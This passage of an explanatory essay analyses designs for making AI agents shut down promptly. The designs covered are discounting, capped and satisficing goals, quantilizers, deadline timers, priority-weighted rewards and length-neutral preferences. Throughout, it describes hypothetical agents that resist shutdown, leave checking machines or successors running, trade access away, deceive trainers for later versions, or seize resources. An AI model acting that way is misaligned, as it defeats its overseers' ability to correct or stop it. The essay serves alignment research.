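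A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad discusses, also depends on how much the agent discounts. Suppose an agent in an unfamiliar situation can either shut down or move towards a state that it can keep returning to, and its rewards make shutting down the best choice. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the other state means that shutting down is no longer the best choice, provided that the discount factor γ is high enough.

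For example, suppose that after the swap, the agent gets a utility of 0 per step when off and 1 per step in the other state, but reaching that state takes ten steps with a utility of −1 each. Staying on is better only if γ is above about 0.933. An agent with γ = 0.99 heads for the other state, while one with γ = 0.9 shuts down because the early losses outweigh the later gains.

Krakovna and Kramar conclude that agents in such situations are likely to avoid shutdown. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have made it perform perfectly in training, so for each one that favours shutdown, there is an equally likely one that doesn't. Thorstad finds this implausible because current systems apply what they have learned to new situations. For example, a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This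 is a good objection to the prediction of how often agents will avoid shutdown, but it doesn't affect the role of γ. Whatever rewards an agent has learned, a lower γ makes it less willing to accept losses now in order to stay active for a long time.

### Successors with longer horizons

An agent with a short horizon has little reason to make sure that its successor has one too. Suppose the laundry robot can write a helper program to fold shirts. One version stops after ten minutes, and the other goes on acquiring folding machines indefinitely. If both fold equally well for the first ten minutes, the robot is indifferent between them, and it prefers the second if that version takes even one second less to write.

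The robot isn't trying to create a long-lived successor, and building one takes time it could spend folding, so this danger is less serious than that of an agent with a reason to extend its influence. But the shrinking utility doesn't penalize such a successor, so the robot may choose whichever program is easier to write.

If an impatient agent plans perfectly, the loss that Tětek and colleagues calculate is no greater when the agent can rewrite itself, because it never has reason to choose a successor that is worse by its own standard. But real agents make mistakes, and discounting makes late mistakes seem small. If an agent's plan is within ε of the best possible at the start, the expected loss from step t onwards, measured at that step, can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), up to the most the agent could earn.

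With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this limit stops protecting against a total loss after about 67 steps. The agent could hand over to a successor that does nothing useful from then on, and still count as nearly optimal when it made the decision. With γ = 0.99, the protection ends after about 917 steps. Tětek and colleagues point out that this wouldn't matter if people cared only about discounted utility, but it becomes serious if the discount was introduced for some other purpose, as it was here, to get the agent to shut down promptly.

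### Trading away the future

An agent that cares only about the near future can also come to serve agents that care about the distant future, because they can both gain from trades when they value the future differently. Suppose another agent offers to help the laundry robot fold for the next ten minutes in return for a permanent password to the building's computers. What the other agent does with the password tomorrow has almost no effect on the robot's utility, so the robot would trade the password for very little help.

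The robot might even build a second system that gathers resources over many years, so that it can promise those resources to anyone who helps with the laundry now. This gives the robot a positive reason to build a long-lived successor, a reason it lacked when it was only choosing between helper programs.

The buyer doesn't need a long horizon either. One short-sighted agent may acquire a resource because another will pay for it in five minutes, and that agent may buy it because a third will pay for it five minutes later. Together, such agents could preserve and accumulate resources for much longer than any of them plans ahead. *Non-myopia stories* lists trade with other AI models among six ways in which a short-sighted model might come to act for the long term. Another is imitation, since a model that simulates people may adopt their long-term aims.

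Agents at different times might also cooperate without communicating. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode would still leave the button alone, as a patient agent would, if it believed that its predecessor reasoned in the same way. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, so it gets 0.

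Refraining looks harmless here, but the essay's concern is that similar reasoning could lead an agent to deceive the people training it, giving up reward now to benefit later versions. An agent might likewise accept a small loss to keep its later self running because it believes its earlier self did the same.

This argument works only for agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents do. An agent that considers only what its action causes would press the button, because pressing can't change what its predecessor did. According to the essay, such an agent would do worse on many decision problems than one that accepts these deals, which gives it an incentive to change how it makes decisions or build a successor that decides differently. A very short horizon weakens that incentive, since the benefits may arrive too late to count.

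Designers could try to discourage such trades by giving the agent negative utility for making them. The penalty would have to apply as soon as the agent made the deal, because the agent would discount a later penalty just as it discounts the harm.

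## Bostrom's bounded paperclip maximiser

An impatient agent may leave long projects alone, but it still needs a reason to stop when it finishes a short one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people, that an agent with a limited goal may never have a reason to stop. Nobody sends this agent a shutdown command, so it has to halt on its own once it has done what it was built to do.

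### A million paperclips

Bostrom imagines an AI that runs a factory with the sole goal of making at least one million paperclips. Suppose its utility is 1 if the paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. The agent keeps making paperclips after it reaches a million, because it has only imperfect evidence that they exist. A reasonable agent never puts the probability of failure at exactly zero, and making more paperclips lowers that probability a little without losing any utility.

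If the goal is exactly one million, the agent has no reason to make extra paperclips, but it can still recount them and inspect each one for defects. It can also build more computers to search for mistakes it hasn't thought of, since it can't rule out that it hallucinated the paperclips or has false memories of making them. Bostrom also considers a goal of between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips, but this fails too because the agent can't be certain it has hit the wider target. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives a version with only ten paperclips.

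Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion. The agent turns much of the reachable universe into equipment that serves its goal, and people lose everything they valued there. This assumes that the agent is too powerful for anyone to stop and that its goal doesn't penalise side effects. Bostrom claims that finding a solution is much harder than convincing oneself that one has found it, not that every design must fail this way.

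Checking has value only if the agent would act on what it learns. A recount, for example, helps because the agent would replace any missing paperclips. Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure of success, and each check lets it find and repair nine in ten of the remaining faults. Its probability of success then rises from 90% to 99%, 99.9%, 99.99% and so on.

### A goal that approaches its ceiling

An agent with a capped goal would have no reason to continue if it could become certain that it had reached the cap. But a designer might instead choose a utility function that keeps rising towards its ceiling without reaching it. For example, if n million paperclips are worth n/(n + 1), then one million are worth 0.5, nine million are worth 0.9 and 99 million are worth 0.99. Even an agent that knew exactly how many paperclips it had made would gain by making more.

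This is the same problem as the ever-better wine, and shrinking deals with it in the same way if the agent receives its utility at shutdown. If γ = 0.999 and the agent starts with one million paperclips and adds a million per step, it does best to shut down after 30 steps, with 31 million.

If the agent can double its stock at every step, it shuts down after nine steps with 512 million paperclips. This faster agent stops sooner but makes far more paperclips. Shrinking utility over time limits how long the agent works, but not how much it builds in that time.

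### When the agent already has its utility

If the agent with the capped goal receives its utility as soon as the paperclips exist, whether or not it ever shuts down, it gains nothing by halting. A check that raises the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.0009 to its expected utility. If that check takes place 1,000 steps later and γ is 0.999, it adds only 0.00033, but this is still more than the agent gains by halting. The gain from checking stays above zero for every positive γ, so shrinking doesn't answer Bostrom's argument in this case.

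Bostrom makes a related point about an agent that expands into space and discounts future resources at a constant rate. The discounting doesn't give the agent a reason to stop expanding eventually. The resources gained by sending out one more probe in 100 million years count for almost nothing by the agent's present standard, but so do the resources needed to send it, because the same factor shrinks both.

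Telling an agent to finish as soon as possible has the same weakness. A delivery robot with this goal won't stop to build computers on the way, since that would delay the parcel. But after the delivery, checking no longer delays anything, so the robot can keep confirming that the parcel arrived for as long as it exists. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that short time horizons should make infrastructure less attractive than direct work on the problem, which is plausible while there is direct work left to do. Bostrom's argument is about what the agent does after that work is finished.

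### When checking delays the payoff

If the agent receives its utility only at shutdown, each check delays the payoff. With one check per step, the numbers are:

| checks before shutdown | probability of success | utility without shrinking | utility with γ = 0.99 | utility with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.9890 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.9791 | 0.9970 |
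| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9702 | 0.9969 |
| 4 | 0.99999 | 0.99999 | 0.9606 | 0.9960 |

With γ = 0.999, the agent shuts down when it is 99.9% sure. A third check would raise its probability of success by about 0.09%, but the delay would lower its utility by 0.1%. With γ = 0.99 it shuts down at 99%, and with γ = 0.9 it shuts down without checking. The agent is still uncertain when it stops, as Bostrom said it would be, but reducing the uncertainty further is no longer worth the delay.

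The agent stops because the next check is too slow, though, not because it is sure enough that it has succeeded. If each check repaired only 1% of the remaining faults, the agent with γ = 0.999 would shut down after ten checks, with a 9% chance that it had failed. A designer who wants reliable paperclips might reasonably prefer it to keep checking.

The result also depends on the agent making only one check per step. If it could make three at once, waiting a single step would give it 0.9999 × 0.999, or about 0.9989, which is better than anything in the last column. Four at once would be slightly better still. Shrinking utility penalises delay but not the use of steel or electricity, so the agent has a reason to build as much checking equipment as it can without waiting another step.

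### Leaving a machine to do the checking

The agent can also avoid most of the delay if it starts a machine that keeps checking and then shuts itself down. Suppose the agent's utility depends on whether the million paperclips eventually exist, and the machine will make this almost certain. The plan is then worth about 0.999 if starting the machine takes one step and about 0.998 if it takes two, compared with 0.997 if the agent makes two checks itself. If starting the machine takes three or more steps, the agent does at least as well by checking for itself.

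If the agent can start the machine without delay, it gains more by leaving the work to the machine when the pressure to shut down quickly is stronger. The gain is about 0.003 when γ = 0.999, 0.02 when γ = 0.99 and 0.1 when γ = 0.9. This agent has a reason to want a helper that runs forever, whereas the laundry robot was indifferent to whether its helper program did.

The agent therefore shuts down promptly, but Bostrom's problem remains because the machine it leaves running keeps recounting the paperclips and building more equipment to count them. Measuring only the time until the agent shut down would wrongly suggest that the design had worked.

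The designers could base the agent's utility only on the paperclips that exist when it shuts down. The agent would then have no reason to start the machine for the sake of its later work. But it would also have no reason to switch off equipment it had already built, and it wouldn't care if the factory burned down a minute after it shut down. Penalising the agent for leaving machines running might help, but the designers would have to specify which machines count. That is similar to Arbital's problem of how to describe switching off without doing anything else.

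### Whether such small doubts matter

After 20 checks, the chance of failure is only 10⁻²¹, but the agent still has a reason to check again. Rounding would eventually hide the gain from another check, as it did on the building site. Designers can't count on rounding to stop the agent, though, because a program that stores the probability of failure instead of success can represent numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁰⁸.

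Repeating the same check also removes only some of the doubt. If there is a one-in-a-million chance the agent's camera is deceiving it, a thousand recounts with that camera won't help. The agent needs a second camera, or a computer that can work out how the first might have failed. The doubts that counting can't settle give the agent a reason to build, which makes Bostrom's example less silly than endless counting sounds.

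The reply is better when further action carries risks of its own. Suppose the agent's chance of failure is down to one in a billion, and it considers seizing a city's power supply to run more checks. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people would fight back and destroy the paperclips, the agent would risk 0.001 of its expected utility to gain at most 0.000000001, so it would do better to leave the power supply alone. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible might accept far worse odds, because success could multiply its paperclips by billions. So the ceiling makes the agent safer, even though it doesn't make it stop.

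The protection depends on people being able to resist. An agent that could take over without risk would lose nothing by doing so, and if people might otherwise melt down its paperclips, controlling those people would also make its goal more secure. Bostrom's argument is about such an agent. It gives a weaker agent a reason to keep running and to make safe checks that use few resources, but not necessarily a reason to build on a large scale.

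### Charging the agent for effort

People stop checking partly because they have other things to do. Designers can give an agent a similar reason to stop by subtracting a little utility for each check. In the running example, the first check adds 0.09 to the agent's expected utility, the second 0.009, the third 0.0009 and the fourth 0.00009. If each check subtracts 0.0005, the agent stops after three.

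This works even if the agent already has the utility for its paperclips, which is when shrinking fails. It also works alongside shrinking, because the utility that a check at a given step loses and the utility it gains shrink together. The number of checks depends only weakly on how much utility each one loses. If the agent found a way to make that loss a million times smaller, it would make nine checks instead of three.

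It is hard to decide what counts as the agent's effort. If only the agent's own work counts, it incurs a single penalty of 0.0005 for starting the checking machine and none for the work the machine then does. Readers commenting on *Superintelligence 12* suggested limiting the agent's energy use, its computing time and the area in which it may act. One wanted the energy limit to cover everything under the agent's control, but said only that this would "somehow" be arranged. Another replied that Bostrom had considered very similar limits and still thought the agent would be extremely difficult to constrain.

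If the machine's work counts too, the agent has a reason to build one that stops. With γ = 0.999, the penalty for an endless series of checks is 0.0005/(1 − γ) = 0.5, while the penalty for three checks is about 0.0015, and they leave only a one-in-10,000 chance of failure. But steep shrinking weakens this incentive, because most of the machine's penalties come later. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for the endless series is only 0.005. If adding an instruction to stop would delay the agent's shutdown by one step, the agent would lose about 10% of its utility, so it would leave the instruction out.

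### Settling for good enough

An agent could satisfice, which means looking for an outcome that is good enough instead of maximising. The term is associated with the economist Herbert Simon. Bostrom's goal of making between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips is one version, but the agent still maximises its chance of hitting that range.

In another version, the agent accepts the first plan it finds with, say, a 95% chance of success. It then has no reason to raise that chance to 99%, but Bostrom points out that nothing makes it choose a modest plan. If the first plan it considers is to convert the galaxy into paperclip factories and checking equipment, that plan meets the 95% threshold and the agent carries it out. Safety therefore depends on the order in which the agent considers plans, and a plan that seems natural to people needn't be the first a machine considers.

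Shrinking adds a time limit to this design. If the agent receives its utility at shutdown and γ = 0.999, a plan that takes more than 51 steps is worth less than 0.95 even if it is certain to succeed, so the agent rejects it. But starting the endless checking machine and then shutting down takes only a step or two, so that plan easily passes. With a threshold of 0.998, this could be the only plan that passes, because the agent can get at most 0.997 by checking for itself.

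Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) explains why capping an agent's utility differs from capping its expected utility. Suppose each paperclip is worth 1 and the agent is 90% sure that it has made ten, so its expected utility is 9. If it is content with an expected utility of 9, it can stop. If the designers instead cap utility itself at 9, its expected utility is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which it can raise to 8.91 by becoming 99% sure. An agent with capped utility is still an ordinary maximiser, so it counts its paperclips obsessively to become more certain.

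Capping expected utility answers the argument about endless checking, but the agent might accept a plan that almost always produces nothing. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 9,000 paperclips also has an expected utility of 9. Designers can exclude this gamble by capping utility as well as expected utility. If no outcome can be worth more than 10, the agent needs at least a 90% chance of some success to reach 9.

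The more serious difficulty, named in Armstrong's title, is that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. An agent that maximises a given utility function does at least as well by that function as one that merely satisfices, so becoming a maximiser is an easy way for a satisficer that can rewrite itself to reach its target. The title's "want" is too strong, since the agent rates all plans that reach 9 equally and might leave its code alone. But its preferences don't rule out the change, and building a separate maximiser would satisfy them just as well. Designers would need a rule for choosing among acceptable plans, and writing a safe one could be as hard as writing a safe utility function.

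Another design gives the agent a target to hit exactly in expectation, so exceeding it is also a failure. Suppose the target is a 95% chance of success, the agent is 90% sure it has succeeded, and one more check would raise that to 99%. The agent could make the check with probability 5/9, since 0.9 + 5/9 × 0.09 = 0.95, and would then have no reason to improve its chances further. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* takes this approach and argues that safety researchers should put much more effort into agents that don't maximise anything. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends it to several targets at once. A destructive plan can also have a 95% chance of success, so hitting the target exactly doesn't guarantee that the agent acts harmlessly.

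### Choosing at random among fairly good actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that limits how hard it searches for the best action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, describes the kind of failure Taylor had in mind: an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no concern for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative is called a quantilizer. It works like this:

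1. The designers choose a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some source they trust, such as the behaviour of competent people.
2. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
4. It picks one of these at random, keeping their relative probabilities.

With q = 1, the agent imitates its source, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser. With q = 0.1, the actions it keeps had a total probability of 0.1 in the base distribution, so it multiplies each probability by ten to make them add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than ten times as likely as it was.

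Suppose the base distribution comes from factory managers who have just made a million paperclips. Most stop after counting once or not at all. About one in ten counts several times and then stops, and one in a million builds checking equipment without end. Endless building ranks highest, so a maximiser would always choose it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it only once in 100,000 times, and otherwise counts several times and stops. Quantilizing also works against the checking machine that shrinking utility failed to stop, as long as people rarely leave such machines running.

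*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. This is reasonably safe without knowing which apple is rotten, as long as you know that the heap is mostly good. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour is a reasonable source for tasks that people already do, but there may be no examples of anyone doing well at a task beyond human ability. If most actions that score well are harmful, choosing at random among them is harmful too. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilization among the decision rules it analyses, so random choice alone doesn't remove that concern.

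The agent also has to choose whole plans at random, not single actions. If it chooses with q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, each choice can be ten times as likely as in the base distribution, so the sequence can be ten billion times as likely. A series of slightly unusual steps could then produce a plan that no person would have followed.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects both satisficers and quantilizers because their safety benefit doesn't justify weakening the agent's planning in every situation, including harmless ones. That judgement rests more on reasoning than on experiments, since the paper notes that researchers haven't tested most such designs in frontier AI systems. Weaker planning might be acceptable for making paperclips, where a competent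 manager's performance is good enough, but not for work that people can't do.

The limit of 1/q can also prevent prompt shutdown. Suppose only 1% of the plans in the base distribution shut down within ten steps of a command. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then follows one of them at most 10% of the time, however highly the utility function ranks them and however steeply utility shrinks. Designers could lower q to 0.01 so that the agent always shut down promptly, but any harmful plan among those it keeps would then be 100 times as likely as in the base distribution. It would be safer to start from a base distribution whose plans already shut down promptly, and the agent may then not need shrinking utility.

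## Deadlines, priority rules and indifference to running time

Designers can try to prevent delay without making the agent impatient about everything it does. They could set a deadline and penalise the agent heavily for missing it, give obedience more weight than any task, or train the agent not to care how long it runs.

### A shutdown timer

A shutdown timer rewards the agent for its task up to a fixed deadline and then penalises it if it is still on. The idea comes from informal discussions of AI safety, and Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, list it among the candidate solutions to the shutdown problem. It works like this:

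1. For T steps, the agent receives a task reward at each step, which always lies between a lowest value a and a highest value b.
2. At the deadline, it receives 0 if it is off and −T × (b − a) × C if it is still on. C is a number above 1 that the designers choose.
3. Nothing that happens later affects its utility.

If some plan is certain to switch the agent off by the deadline, an agent that maximises expected utility will be off by then with probability at least 1 − 1/C.

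Suppose the deadline is 600 steps away, the reward per step is between 0 and 1, and C is 100. The penalty is then 600 × 1 × 100 = 60,000, and the agent shuts down by the deadline with a probability of at least 99%. If its best plan left it on at the deadline with a probability of more than 1%, the expected penalty would be more than 600. The whole task can earn at most 600, so the plan's expected utility would be below 0. But a plan that is certain to switch the agent off in time earns at least 0, so the first plan couldn't be the best.

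The general proof has the same steps. If a plan shuts the agent down in time with probability p, its expected utility is at most

T × b − (1 − p) × T × (b − a) × C.

When p is below 1 − 1/C, this is less than T × a, the least that a plan certain to end in shutdown can earn.

The 1% is a worst case, because the agent would accept that much risk only if doing so raised its earnings from zero to the full 600. To earn one extra unit, it would accept at most a one-in-60,000 chance of missing the deadline.

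With a timer, the agent doesn't have to discount its work. A reward at step 599 counts in full, whereas with γ = 0.99 it would count for only 0.24% of its value. The agent is still time-consistent, because its deadline is fixed. It also has no reason to slow down its clock, since it can foresee that it would then miss the real deadline.

### Working until the last step

The timer limits how long the agent runs, but it doesn't make the agent stop early. If every step of work earns something, the agent works for as long as it safely can. Suppose each step of work earns 1, and each attempt to switch off takes one step and has a 10% chance of failing. Reserving four steps for attempts leaves a one-in-10,000 chance of missing the deadline, an expected loss of 6. Reserving five reduces that loss to 0.6, and a sixth would reduce it by less than the 1 the agent could earn by working. So the agent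 works for 595 steps and then tries to switch off.

The agent also doesn't respond to a shutdown command. If people tried to switch it off at step 100, it could lose as much as 500 units of reward, so it has a reason to stop them. The timer's proponent concedes this and describes the method as a way of limiting optimisation, since nobody can correct the agent during its run.

Designers could start the timer when a shutdown command arrives. With a deadline ten steps later, the agent would have at most ten steps to prepare for shutdown, and it could still plan for the distant future before the command. Unlike the limit from shrinking, this limit wouldn't depend on the ratio between the best and worst shutdown. But the command would end the work that gives the agent utility, so the agent would again have a reason to prevent it.

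One of the methods in Armstrong and O'Rourke's 2017 paper on indifference also moves an agent from one reward function to another, but without letting it anticipate the change. Their agent would start a job that takes 700 steps even if the change was due at step 600, and it would gather resources for an indefinite future. The agent with a timer knows its deadline and wouldn't start the job. The timer's proponent therefore considers it a solution to a different and easier problem.

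A fixed deadline also limits what the agent can do. Thornley and colleagues doubt that any duration is both long enough for a capable agent to be useful and short enough to be safe. People could instead use many short runs, with the agent shutting down after each one unless they start another. But if training rewarded one run for what a later run achieved, the agent could learn to value being restarted and might then try to influence the people who decide whether to restart it.

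All this applies to an agent that maximises the utility its designers wrote down. A learning algorithm can account for the deadline if it receives the current step as an input and works backwards from the last step. But the trained system may still have learned a goal with no deadline, which the proof doesn't rule out, and the difference might appear only in situations that training didn't cover.

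### Doubt about the clock and about being off

The proof also assumes that some plan switches the agent off with certainty. One critic of the timer pointed out that the agent might not be sure it had shut down. It would then have a reason to keep some control over the world after its shutdown, for instance through a machine that checks whether the agent is off and shuts it down if it isn't. This is Bostrom's argument about counting paperclips, applied to shutdown.

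The proponent replied that treating shutdown as certain is a fair approximation. A cosmic ray could make any switch fail, but an agent that learns by trial and error would probably never see that happen. The proponent added that the argument might need the stronger assumption that every action has an alternative with the same effects on the world that also switches the agent off.

The critic answered that no plan is certain to work. Under Cromwell's rule, a reasoner should never assign a probability of 0 or 1 to something that could turn out otherwise. This objection weakens the guarantee only slightly. If the best available plan succeeds with probability 0.999, the same proof shows that the agent shuts down in time with probability at least 0.989 instead of 0.99.

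The agent's motive to insure itself against failing to shut down is harder to remove. With a penalty of 60,000, a one-in-1,000 chance of failure is an expected loss of 60, so the agent would give up as much as 60 steps of work to eliminate it. Eliminating a one-in-a-million chance is worth 0.06 steps. The proponent argues that if designers don't make C too large, this gain won't justify the effort of building a successor. But a designer who wanted a 99.99% guarantee would have to raise C to 10,000, and the agent would then give up as much as six steps of work to eliminate the same one-in-a-million chance.

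The critic's best point is that effort may not matter to an agent with spare time. If it finishes its task halfway through the run, it gives up nothing by spending the rest on insurance, so even 0.06 is enough. The proponent suggested that the agent could minimise something like its energy use once it had maximised its expected utility. That would help only if the agent reached the maximum, and an agent with some remaining doubt can usually raise its expected utility a little more.

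Uncertainty about the time is less of a problem before the deadline, because it makes the agent stop sooner. One more step of work earns at most 1, while being late loses 60,000, so the agent stops once the chance that the deadline has passed exceeds about one in 60,000.

The effect reverses if the agent's utility ends at the deadline with no penalty. Such an agent gains nothing by switching off, and it may gain by continuing if its clock is fast. An agent that has already incurred a one-off penalty is in the same position. Designers can avoid this by repeating the penalty at later steps, although any doubt about whether the shutdown worked then matters more.

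### Putting obedience first

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes a reward in which obedience outweighs everything else, instead of a deadline. An assistant and a person play a game in rounds. In each round, the assistant can act without permission, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it act or switches it off. Neither sees the full state of the world.

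The assistant's reward has five parts:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Access to the switch: 0 if its move leaves the chance that the off-switch works unchanged, and as low as −1 if it changes that chance.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: between 0 and −1, depending on how much its move changes a set of other measures compared with doing nothing. One such measure could be whether its own values have stayed the same.
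5. The task: any value between −B and B.

The assistant adds these up after multiplying each by a weight. The weights w₁ to w₅ fall from the first part to the last, and they must also satisfy

- w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + B × w₅
- w₃ > w₄/2 + B × w₅
- w₄ > 2B × w₅/c,

where c is the size of the smallest side effect that registers under caution.

If B is 1, w₅ is 1 and c is 0.1, the weights could be 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Acting without approval then loses 2 × 34 = 68, while the most the assistant could gain from truthfulness, caution and the task combined is 44 + 21 + 2 = 67. A lie loses 44, which is more than the 23 available from caution and the task. Even the smallest side effect loses 2.1, slightly more than the difference of 2 between the best and worst task results.

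The task reward has to be bounded, as in the simpler example where shutdown was worth 100, because otherwise no finite weight on obedience would be enough. The total is still a single number, as in ordinary expected utility, but its weights make it behave like a strict order of priorities. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth.

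This deals with postponement differently from shrinking. The agent loses 68 for every unapproved step, however much one more step might improve the result. The loss doesn't fall over time, so a small gain never becomes enough to justify another step.

But the game leaves out much of the difficulty. The assistant shuts down as soon as the person chooses to switch it off, so it has no steps in which to lower a crane or secure a load. It also has to wait for approval every time it acts, and giving that approval could take up most of the person's day. Carey raised a similar worry about agents that defer whenever they can.

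### When the agent learns its priorities imperfectly

A real agent would have to learn the five parts, and it would plan imperfectly. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the probability of disobeying, lying or causing a side effect is at most a constant times the total error, which is the planner's shortfall plus four times the largest error in the learned reward. With the weights above, the constant is about 11, so if the total error is 0.001, the probability of failure is at most about 1.1%. Most of the 11 comes from the narrow gap between 2.1 and 2, and the designers could reduce the constant by giving caution more weight and adjusting the weights above it.

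The guarantee is much weaker over several rounds. An assistant might accept a loss in one round for the sake of gains in later ones, including further rewards for deference. The theorem for repeated games therefore requires each safety margin to be larger than anything the future could contribute. It discounts later rounds by γ, and the condition can hold only if γ is very small:

1. Let Δ be the smallest of the three margins. The weight on caution must then be at least Δ.
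2. The rules for the other weights make the weights on truthfulness and access to the switch at least Δ each, and the weight on deference at least 2Δ.
3. The weights therefore add up to more than 5Δ, and the theorem allows for a future contribution of twice that sum times γ/(1 − γ).
4. For Δ to be larger than 10Δ × γ/(1 − γ), γ has to be below 1/11.

At that discount factor, the next round counts for less than 10% of its value and the one after for less than 1%. This method needs a steeper discount for its guarantee than almost any agent described so far, even though it seemed to avoid shrinking utility. Its assistant might behave well with a higher γ, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

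The limit on the probability of failure also grows with the length of the game. It is multiplied by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round. With γ = 0.05, this factor is 21 for two rounds, about 168,000 for five and about 540 billion for ten. Tiny errors can then push the limit past 100%, where it guarantees nothing. This happens because late mistakes seem small to an impatient agent, as Tětek and colleagues identified.

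Nayebi also derives a condition under which people do at least as well as if they had switched the assistant off immediately. In the repeated game, the condition holds only if every safe round earns the highest possible task reward, and even then it leaves no room for error. The one-round results are therefore useful, but they don't yet extend to an agent that runs for a long time.

Limiting the number of steps also helps auditors check agents that someone has tampered with. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules, because such a program could also solve the halting problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. If auditors ask only about a limited number of steps, a randomised algorithm can answer in a reasonable time, and they can prove the answer to others without revealing how the agent works.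 "Does it shut down within ten steps of the command?" is limited in this way but "does it shut down eventually?" isn't, so designers have a good reason to define prompt shutdown as shutdown within a specific number of steps.

### Not caring how long a run lasts

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests removing the agent's preference for longer or shorter runs. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is one run of the agent up to its shutdown. The agent may prefer one ten-step run to another, but it has no preference between any ten-step run and any eleven-step run, however good or bad either is.

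Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered both, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Such an agent can have incomplete preferences, which Thornley illustrates with ice cream. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Ordinary utility numbers can't represent this pattern, so it falls outside Thornley's earlier theorem that agents with complete preferences are rarely indifferent to the shutdown button.

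Choosing at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it would be a bad result. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world never chooses directly between run lengths. Whatever it does, it could be shut down earlier or later, so its actions only change the probability of each run length. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never revise that probability, whatever evidence it saw.

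Thornley then argues that an agent won't give anything up to change the probabilities of outcomes it has no preference between. Suppose a shop gives away ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. A customer who has no preference between the flavours won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. In the same way, the agent won't give anything up to make a long run more likely than a short one. Thornley calls this neutrality. Under this rule, the agent chooses one action over another if the first is at least as good for every possible run length and better for at least one.

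In Thornley's example, an agent that values only paperclips can allow shutdown or use up one paperclip's worth of effort to resist it:

| action | paperclips if the run is short | paperclips if the run is long | expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2, finds that allowing shutdown is better in both columns, and allows it. The proposal's main attraction is that the agent allows shutdown even though its goal is badly chosen, so designers have to train one simple pattern of choice instead of getting all of its values right.

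### Delay after the command

Neutrality removes the agent's reason to spend resources on delaying shutdown, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to hurry. Suppose the shutdown command has arrived and the agent can either press its own off-switch or make one more paperclip. Making the paperclip leaves it with at least as many paperclips for every possible run length, and more for some, so a neutral agent makes the paperclip. Thornley notes that, in general, neutral agents don't seek shutdown when doing so uses resources they could spend on their goals.

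People, or a mechanism that the command triggers directly, must therefore switch the agent off. A neutral agent won't use any resources to interfere with either. Thornley also suggests that designers could measure a run's length only up to the moment the agent receives the shutdown signal. The agent's lack of preference would then cover when the signal comes but not how fast the agent shuts down afterwards, so the designers would still need a deadline, a discount or an automatic switch for those last steps.

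### Where ordinary discounting still enters

Neutrality alone often doesn't determine which action the agent chooses. Suppose one action earns a user $1 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. The first is better for a short run and the second for a long one. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an action's utilities across the possible run lengths and ignores how the action changes how likely each length is. With equal weight on both lengths, the first action scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

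The designers can choose other weights, and the agent then acts as if each run length had a fixed probability that it couldn't influence. They might weight the lengths as if every step carried a 1% chance of shutdown, which is equivalent to discounting with γ = 0.99. If there are infinitely many possible lengths, the weights must keep the sum finite, and a constant chance of shutdown at each step is one way to do this.

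An ordinary discount factor γ can also make the agent finish its tasks sooner within runs of any given length, as Thornley and colleagues point out. The factor no longer has to be low enough to make the agent give up a better shutdown, so the agent can plan much further ahead.

### Objections to neutrality

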